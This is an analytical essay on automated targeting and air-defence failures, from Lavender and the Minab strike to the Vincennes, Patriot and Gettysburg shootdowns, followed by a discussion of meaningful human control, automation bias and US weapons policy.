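Most public detail about Lavender comes from the magazine *+972*, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an article in April 2024. They said that Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 of them. They also said that a check of a sample had found about one in ten marked wrongly. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. The dispute remains open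 because the public cannot inspect the system.

When a program searches a large population for members of an armed group, it is hard to keep the share of errors on its list low. Suppose a territory has a million adults, 30,000 of whom belong to the group. A program that correctly marks 90 per cent of the members and wrongly marks 1 per cent of everyone else produces a list of 27,000 members and 9,700 other people, so more than a quarter of the list is wrong. To reduce that to one in ten, the program could wrongly mark only about 0.3 per cent of non-members. A SAGE center had to search only the few hundred aircraft in its sector, and flight plans accounted for most of those.

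*Killing in the Intelligence Age*, an undergraduate thesis, traces the Israeli systems to the tracking of phones and other signals by American-led forces in the wars of the 2000s. It finds similarities in the technology and in the assumptions of the institutions that adopted it. This proposed history is much shorter than one that begins with SAGE, though a student thesis is modest evidence for it.

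### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The mission saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

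The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images that show the school inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited press reports that a US military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

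Maven's role is disputed. Albergotti's sources, who included former officers, blamed people. They said the base had probably been on a target list for years, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. Unless the reviewers compared new satellite photographs with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the entry. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since even a simple internet search would have found the school.

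O'Connor summarises other press accounts that cited US officials and blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three people who told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had alerts to re-check old intelligence, and that staff had ignored them for "expediency". Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

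These accounts all agree that people left an old record uncorrected and approved a strike based on it. They disagree about whether Maven recommended the site, and whether a recommendation made officers less careful. Albergotti's point about the internet search shows that software could have caught the error if somebody had set it to look, but it doesn't show that Maven was doing so. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his statement doesn't show what that person saw or how long they looked.

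A log from Maven as complete as Sackman's recordings of SAGE exercises could show when someone last checked the entry, whether an alert appeared and who dismissed it.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies how the military already works. He thought checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

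### Continuity or a break?

MacWillie traces many, perhaps most, present-day forms of surveillance to SAGE. SAGE showed that a real-time computer could turn signals from distant sensors into information to act on. Igloo White then did the same on the ground. MacWillie adds that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which designed SAGE, also designed much of today's mass-surveillance technology.

The link to Igloo White is the best supported, since the two shared scientists as well as a design. The claim about surveillance in general is weaker, because MacWillie cites only a single National Security Agency slide for Lincoln's later role. The Dowding system also used the same basic arrangement before SAGE, without a computer. Geoghegan, a media historian, suggests that in air defence from the First World War to SAGE, the continuing problem of control matters more for some purposes than the change from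 analogue to digital machines.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde write that armed forces have long hoped that, with enough data about an enemy, they can calculate which targets to destroy to win. They trace this hope from bombing theorists of the 1920s through the sensors in Laos and the precision strikes of the 1990s to the war in Gaza. They argue that the approach favours whatever sensors can measure and leaves out why an enemy fights. In Iraq and Afghanistan the US Army sent teams to study local culture, but commanders largely set their work aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over.

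If the belief goes back to the 1920s, SAGE cannot have been its source, though SAGE may have given those who held it better equipment. The belief explains well why commanders reported progress in Laos, and again in Iran, as a number of targets struck. It does much less to explain why a particular program marks the wrong building or person.

The difference between written rules and trained models matters more in choosing targets on the ground. An engineer could calculate on paper how often noise would trigger the eight-in-sixteen rule for radar pulses, and SAGE's programmers could trace its steering error to a missing turning radius in the instructions. Engineers can't trace an image model's error to a written instruction in this way, because its answer comes from a very large set of numbers that no person chose. They learn how it behaves mainly by testing it on examples, and those tests may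 be a poor guide to its performance if the enemy changes its habits or the fighting moves to a place that looks different.

The change to trained systems was gradual. Like today's systems, Callero's missile-defence program of 1967 learned its weights from examples and depended on whoever supplied the correct answers. But Callero had written its features himself and could read each weight.

Based on the public evidence, the Minab strike fits the older pattern. A 1960s computer could also have kept an outdated entry, and a simple written rule could have flagged any target that nobody had checked for several years. If the Pentagon's findings show that a trained model moved the school up the list, then the newer kind of error also played a part.

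The difference between written rules and training on examples matters much more for Lavender, as *+972* described it. One officer told the magazine that the people who trained the system had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers among their examples. With written rules, somebody would have had to state that rescue workers counted as militants, and a colleague could have read that and objected. In a trained system, a few labels among thousands can have the same effect and are easier to miss.

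## How have automated air defences performed in combat?

Automated air defences have done well against ballistic missiles and rockets, although the figures usually come from the armed forces that use them. They have done worse at distinguishing those threats from aircraft. Between 1988 and 2024, American crews using them shot down an airliner and three friendly jets. Some failures began with bad data, and others began when people misread accurate data.

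### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the US Navy's successor to NTDS. Aegis links a long-range radar to computers and missile launchers. On 3 July 1988 the ship was near the Strait of Hormuz, firing at small Iranian boats, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iran's air force. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

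The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's computers. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and answering IFF queries with a civilian code, but the crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

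The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with an IFF reading. An operator selected the aircraft's track as it left Bandar Abbas and held it for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his IFF equipment accepted replies stayed over the airfield, because he had to move it by hand. The equipment briefly showed a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main computer never attached the code to the airliner's track, but the operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens.

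When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing height. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking his own display, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The captain's large screens could show a track's position, course and speed, but not its current height.

Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had confused distance with height, or had read out distances that others took for heights. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new evidence to fit what he expects. One crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. On the tapes, the airliner was at that height and distance only 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling.

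Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At about 380 knots, the aircraft took a minute and a half to cover the next ten miles. Meanwhile one of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books fell off the desks in the control room. One man stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

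The public version of the inquiry leaves out how the crew had set up the combat system, but it shows that people released the missiles. A supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned a key.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He blamed stress and lack of time, found no negligence, and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was diving had influenced Rogers. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had decided whether he fired, while General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". The timing supports Crist's view, because Rogers gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first such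 report, but by then the aircraft was also nearly too close for his missiles.

Time summed up the leaked findings in the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*, but the inquiry also found faults in the equipment's design. Fogarty recommended making the IFF area follow the selected track and letting the large screens show height. Crowe, who had seen a reconstruction, wanted the captain to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

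Experience may also have misled the crew. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so the crew may have expected a suspicious track to be military. Yet at least 1,775 airline flights passed through the region's Oman control centre in a single week. Most airliners gave ships no reason to challenge them, but Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late and was still flying low.

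The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Some of its crew thought it was an airliner, and its captain judged it harmless, partly because he didn't consider the F-14 much of a threat to ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards *Sides* and he was not fighting gunboats.

### A slow clock at Dhahran, 1991

Patriot is a US Army missile system originally designed to shoot down aircraft over Europe and to move every few hours. During the Gulf War, the Army used it to guard fixed sites against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error.

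When the radar found a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the Scud was outside the gate, the system did not track it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program had to convert the count into seconds. In binary, one tenth is a fraction that never ends, like one third in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store it. GAO's figures fit a stored value of 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. Each tenth of a second was therefore too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

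3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

GAO puts the resulting shift in the range gate at 687 metres, assuming a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 mph, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the shift is five times what it was after 20 hours, by which time the gate was already missing its target.

GAO does not explain why the timing error affected the prediction. Prediction uses the interval between two times, so the same error in both would cancel out. For the gate to move by the full amount, the program must have compared the faulty time with a more accurate one.

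The battery's mode made no difference because the computer could not track the Scud, which left the crew with no target to approve or reject.

The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 per cent, the point at which Patriot lost the target, after 20 hours. Army officials did not work this out because they assumed nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

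GAO's subtitle attributes the failure to a software problem, and the program was wrong, but the vague warning was as much a cause of the deaths as the rounding error. A crew that knew the 20-hour limit could have worked around the error by restarting the computer every 12 hours.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights, 2003

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, studied its performance. Its members included Robert Everett, one of SAGE's designers. Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Enough other sensors observed eight of these engagements for the task force to call them successes, and it judged the ninth a probable success.

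In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. One aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), and the other was a US Navy F/A-18. The system classified one aircraft as a missile designed to home in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed the system's radar.

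The Board found three main weaknesses. The military IFF system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot also received too little information from other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, the system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries encountered nine missiles and about 41,000 allied flights.

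Even a very reliable classifier would have made mistakes in those conditions. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, 41,000 flights could have produced up to 2.5 million encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft, though the real number was lower because no battery saw every flight. At the upper figure, a system that wrongly fired in one encounter in a million would shoot down two or three aircraft.

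Patriot had labelled these crews' jets as missiles, which it was supposed to attack, so a ban on shooting down aircraft could not have saved them. The Army had not assigned Patriot to shoot down aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol said that, with Iraq's air force grounded, Patriot had no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane.

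The British military's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and neglected false alarms. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions, along with better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control would help only if operators also had better evidence, because even a careful operator has little reason to overrule the computer when the battery has faulty IFF and no outside radar data.

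### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing missiles and drones at ships there for more than a year. Just before two in the morning local time on 22 December, *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

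*Gettysburg* also had Aegis, but its crew, unlike that of *Vincennes*, had poor information. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data link that shares tracks and positions among ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two can be confused because a jet coming in to land and a cruise missile both fly low towards the carrier.

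TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists further problems found by the Navy's investigation. IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had a faulty radar. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other types of ship. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

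The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. The Navy redacted much of the report, so it is not publicly clear how long he had to decide or what mode the combat system was in. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so a quick order might have stopped the second. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

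Investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense (2025). They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and not speaking up about warning signs. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises a lack of joint training. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that day's air strikes. Helping with the plan would have made the crew more likely to know which jets were still in the air.

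The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025 but disciplined nobody in 1988. The investigators thought that Hodges could have learned about the faults and prepared for them, though his removal seems harsh if one compares only the equipment, since Rogers had accurate data on his ship and Hodges did not. They also criticised senior officers, and the commander of US naval forces in Europe and Africa admitted that he had failed to assess the risks that had built up in the group.

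### Port Shuaiba, 2026

Radar never detected the Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026), an ABC News report, describes the Army's findings. Alarms had repeatedly sent soldiers into their bunkers overnight. The third alarm came at 7 a.m., and the all-clear followed two and a half hours later. As the soldiers returned to work, they heard an unusual sound for about ten seconds before the drone hit the command center.

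The all-clear showed only that the defenders could see no threat, but the soldiers had to act as if there was none. Planners had also sent them to the port because intelligence suggested Iran was unlikely to attack it.

The Army assigned no blame and recommended no discipline. It said American and allied forces had intercepted "most" of the Iranian attacks, which included hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones. In an attack that large, many weapons can get through even when the interception rate is high. If Iran launched 2,000 drones and the defenders stopped 95 per cent, 100 would get through.

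### Who counted the interceptions?

An interception rate depends on which attacks go into the total and what counts as a success. The total can include every missile launched, only those heading for something valuable, or only those the defence fired at. Success can mean that the interceptor exploded near the target, that it destroyed the warhead, or that nothing on the ground was damaged.

Estimates of Patriot's success in 1991 differ widely. President George H. W. Bush said during the war that Patriot had stopped 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. The Army later lowered its own estimates, and in September 1992 GAO reported that the strongest evidence supported a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. Most of the evidence was too weak to settle whether Patriot had succeeded, so the other 91 per cent were not necessarily failures. Portable data recorders could have provided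 better evidence, but GAO's Dhahran review found that American commanders had refused to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the Army learned about the clock error.

The 2003 count is much more reliable, since several sensors observed the engagements, but it covers only nine missiles. A system that stops 72 per cent of missiles on average still has about a one in 20 chance of stopping nine in a row. The Defense Science Board also noted that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

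Iron Dome, which Israel has used against short-range rockets since 2011, has faced far more targets. The Israeli military's figures for the fighting of November 2012 show the effect of the choice of total:

| Outcome | Rockets |
|---|---|
| Fell in open areas | 875 |
| Intercepted | 421 |
| Failed at launch | 152 |
| Hit built-up areas | 58 |
| Total | 1,506 |

Iron Dome intercepted 28 per cent of all the rockets, or 88 per cent if only those that were intercepted or hit built-up areas are counted. The second figure is the fairer measure, because the system is designed not to fire at rockets predicted to land in open ground. Even this figure may understate its performance, since some of the 58 rockets that hit built-up areas may have landed in towns out of reach of any battery.

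Postol disputed Israel's claims. He studied videos of the interceptors' smoke trails and argued that many interceptors approached from angles at which they could rarely destroy a warhead. His critics pointed to the small number of casualties, but Israel's sirens and shelters also reduce casualties, so the low number does not by itself prove a high interception rate. Radar records and recovered warheads would be better evidence, but the Israeli military holds most of them.

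The US Navy has an impressive record in the Red Sea, but no comparable success rate is public. By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation, and the Navy had reported no hits on its warships. Some of those missiles and drones would have missed anyway. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a missile that, according to CNN, had come within about a mile of the ship and was seconds away.

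### Why missiles and rockets are easier

Once its engine stops, an unguided rocket or a simple ballistic missile follows a path set by gravity and air resistance, so a computer can predict where it will land. Gunners' predictors in the 1940s also assumed a predictable path, but their targets were bombers, whose pilots could change course. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket launched at 45 degrees travels a distance equal to its speed squared divided by gravitational acceleration, which is 16.3 kilometres at 400 metres per second. An error of 1 per cent in the measured speed moves the predicted landing point by about 330 metres, so several seconds of good radar data are often enough to determine whether a town is in danger.

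These weapons are also easier to identify, since no airliner flies at five times the speed of sound. Rockets have nobody on board, so if Iron Dome fires at a harmless one, it wastes an expensive interceptor, whereas a crew that fires at a harmless aircraft can kill hundreds of people. Because a false alarm does little harm, it is reasonable to let a machine fire quickly.

An aircraft's path, by contrast, is weak evidence of what its pilot intends. Flight 655 flew directly towards *Vincennes* because its route to Dubai passed over the ship. Friendly jets also fly towards the ships and bases that air defences protect, because they land there.

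Cruise missiles and radar-homing missiles are harder to tell from aircraft than ballistic missiles are, because they can fly at the same speeds and heights as aircraft. Crews or computers mistook friendly jets for them in 2003 and 2024. Slow drones are even harder to identify because they can resemble light aircraft or birds, and radar may not detect them if they fly low.

### Sorting the failures

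| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sensing | At Port Shuaiba, radar never detected the drone. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before firing. |
| Classification | The crew of *Vincennes* took an airliner for a fighter. Patriot in 2003 labelled two jets as missiles, and *Gettysburg*'s crew made the same mistake. |
| Software | Patriot's clock error hid the Scud at Dhahran. Aegis software contributed to *Gettysburg*'s IFF trouble. |
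| Interface | On *Vincennes*, the IFF area did not follow the track, and the large screens did not show height. Patriot's displays in 2003 suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. |
| Training | Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust the software. *Gettysburg* had trained too little with its carrier group. |
| Rules of engagement | After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, American captains in the Gulf could fire without waiting for an attack. In 2003 Patriot crews could fire in self-defence at what the system labelled a radar-homing missile. |

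The entries under rules of engagement are the most debatable. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly and recommended no change to them. The rules had a sound purpose, since the attack on *Stark* had killed 37 sailors on a ship that never fired back. But they made the crew's mistaken identification more dangerous, because Rogers could act on it before the aircraft had done anything hostile.

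All three cases in which crews shot down aircraft involved trouble with IFF. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence may mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a fault in the ship's equipment. Better IFF would have helped in 2003 and 2024. It would have helped Flight 655 less, because the aircraft's transponder replied correctly to every interrogation with a civilian code. Crowe argued that even without the false military reading, Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a possible enemy, because an attacker could also send a civilian code.

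## Does a person at the console amount to human control?

Officers decided to fire the missiles that hit Flight 655 and the Navy jet over the Red Sea. Patriot's operators were at their consoles in 2003 when the system labelled two friendly jets as missiles. If human control requires only a person who can approve or stop a shot, armed forces mostly have it already. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to start a debate about what more human control should require.

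The international relations scholars Bode and Watts give the most detailed answer for air defence. They argued in 2021 that the operator's control has become "effectively meaningless" in some decisions.

### From controller to supervisor

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. Where they could find the data, they recorded how long each system takes to fire after detecting a target in automatic mode, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems take about six seconds. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten, and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. An operator who divided ten seconds equally among 36 targets would have less than a third of a second for each.

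They conclude that, as manufacturers gradually upgraded the software, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. The operator now has little to do most of the time, but must notice the rare case when the machine is wrong and stop it within seconds. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that the requirement for human control could come to mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

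The catalogue is limited evidence for this shift. It draws on public sources, including advertising by manufacturers, who benefit from making their systems sound fast. Bode and Watts also could not see the rules that crews follow, and a system with an automatic mode may spend most of its service in manual mode. They rely on five shootdowns for evidence of what operators do: Flight 655, the airliners lost over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and the two jets that Patriot hit in 2003.

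They also claim that decades of this practice have led states to treat a reduced role for the operator as appropriate without ever debating it, and that this unspoken norm could undermine attempts to write a stricter standard into law.

Some of this acceptance was open. In 2014 a British defence minister told Parliament that people found the targets for all but a few defensive systems, such as Phalanx, which still needed a person to authorise firing. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work in fairly controlled settings, aim at munitions and let a person override them. Governments have said much less in public about how much time and information the operator has to decide, so the claim of an unspoken norm is more convincing if it is limited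 to those questions.

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control and want them included in international law. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must know enough about the situation around them. They must also be able to question the machine's choice, for example by checking it against other sources, and to stop the attack.

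The crew of *Gettysburg* fell short on all three, since they did not know their IFF was failing, thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and relied too heavily on the ship's technology. NORAD's officers did better in June 1980 because they could compare the false warning with data from satellites and radars.

### Why supervising is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the supervisor's problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Licklider had made a similar complaint about military systems in 1960.

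Bainbridge added that the operator also has to take over when the automation fails. This requires skills that fade without practice, and knowledge of the current situation that someone who has only been watching may lack. If the computer was installed because it decides faster than a person, the person cannot check each decision in time. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

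Watching for rare events is difficult in itself. In research for the RAF during the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in steps and report occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

The US Army did roughly the opposite of what Bainbridge recommended. According to Bode and Watts, it was so confident in Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 war that it reduced Patriot crews' training and experience. The officer who decided to fire on the British Tornado was a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training. An Army review later criticised a "blind faith in technology", but a trial of better training did not go as planned and changed little.

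Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In errors of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and in errors of commission, they follow its bad advice. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose a system labels 99.9 per cent of tracks correctly, and an operator with ten seconds to look labels 95 per cent correctly. If their errors are independent, the system will be right in about 98 per cent of their disagreements. An operator who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore always defer to the system, but would then only add delay. The operator is useful only if they have evidence the system lacks, or if firing by mistake does so much more harm than holding fire by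 mistake that any doubt justifies waiting.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives *Vincennes* as an example and says that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner. That overstates what Aegis could do, since the Pentagon's inquiry noted that the system could not determine aircraft types. But the ship's equipment did show a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian code, and the crew believed otherwise, so training them to be more suspicious of computers would not have helped.

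### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested both errors in an experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten trials, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most trials they then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and whether the advice was right. To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier trials, in which participants could check the AI's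 advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated for trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, as a share of easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to let the AI mislead them. They were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was barely above chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI (third row). The experiment cannot show that military training caused the gap. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become common, and fewer than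 half of the cadets invited completed it.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as widespread algorithm aversion, but the percentages probably exaggerate it. The public's figure is a percentage of 1,592 trials. If 702 people each did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, there would be about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice in total. The 1,592 trials therefore seem to include those in which the person's first answer already agreed with the advice. If half the advice was correct, about 90 per cent of the people who received correct advice did not switch, and many of them probably already had the right answer.

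The result on automation bias is encouraging, but the cadets were looking at pictures, with nobody's life at stake. They also had no experience with the adviser. A Patriot operator may have seen the system label thousands of tracks correctly, and Lyell and Coiera's review would predict the most bias after that kind of experience. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters told them that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested. It is sensible to trust an adviser more if it really is well tested, but the Army had also trained its Patriot crews to trust their software.

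### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an accident involving a technical system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

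In 2023 an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces over the shooting down of Flight 752 and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the missile unit. Victims' families objected that more senior officials had escaped trial. Bode and Watts argue more generally that individual operators often answer for failures in how others designed and organised the system.

The American cases fit Elish's idea less well. The Navy punished nobody over Flight 655. Investigators of the *Gettysburg* shootdown criticised senior officers as well as the captain, who they thought could have found out about the faults. An operator who controls little of a system can still be careless. Elish's idea is a reason to look beyond the last person who touched the controls, but it does not settle how much blame that person deserves. Bode and Watts's three conditions could help settle that, because an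 operator who lacked the information or time to question the machine's output should carry less blame.

Elish's argument also implies a danger in any rule that simply requires a human operator. A government could comply by putting someone at the console who has no real chance of catching an error but would take the blame when one occurs.

### What five failures can show

Bode and Watts chose their five cases because something had gone wrong in each, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. They write that friendly jets accounted for two of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003, a share the Army considered unacceptable. But the other nine were Iraqi missiles, and nobody knows how many a crew with more direct control would have stopped.

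People also shoot down the wrong aircraft without automated weapons. A Soviet pilot and his commanders shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them by sight for Iraqi helicopters, and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that each kind of defence encountered as well as the number it hit, but no such figures are public.

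Flight 655 also fits poorly as an example of passive supervision, because the crew of *Vincennes* were busy and ignored accurate data. Bode and Watts attribute the disaster to the complexity of human-machine interaction. That explanation applies whether a crew trusts its equipment too much or too little, so it is hard to think of a shootdown that would contradict it.

The case studies are better evidence of how supervision fails, as it did when Patriot crews lacked the time and information to overrule what their screens showed.

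### What the rules allow

Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence uses lethal fire. Bode and Watts report that nobody has defined the phrase. They also report Hawley's view that the law has had little effect on how the systems are built or used.

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defensive weapons such as Phalanx are exempt from this review if they protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles and do not target people.

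The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This gives Bode and Watts's theory some support, because the exemptions now include cases with no one on board to protect. The addition is still far from a general permission, and the department published it openly.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a further update, and a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. The draft would require that operators can monitor and stop a weapon, and that the weapon records how it selected targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The register would help with the main weakness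 of Bode and Watts's evidence, because a near miss reveals a fault before it kills anybody.

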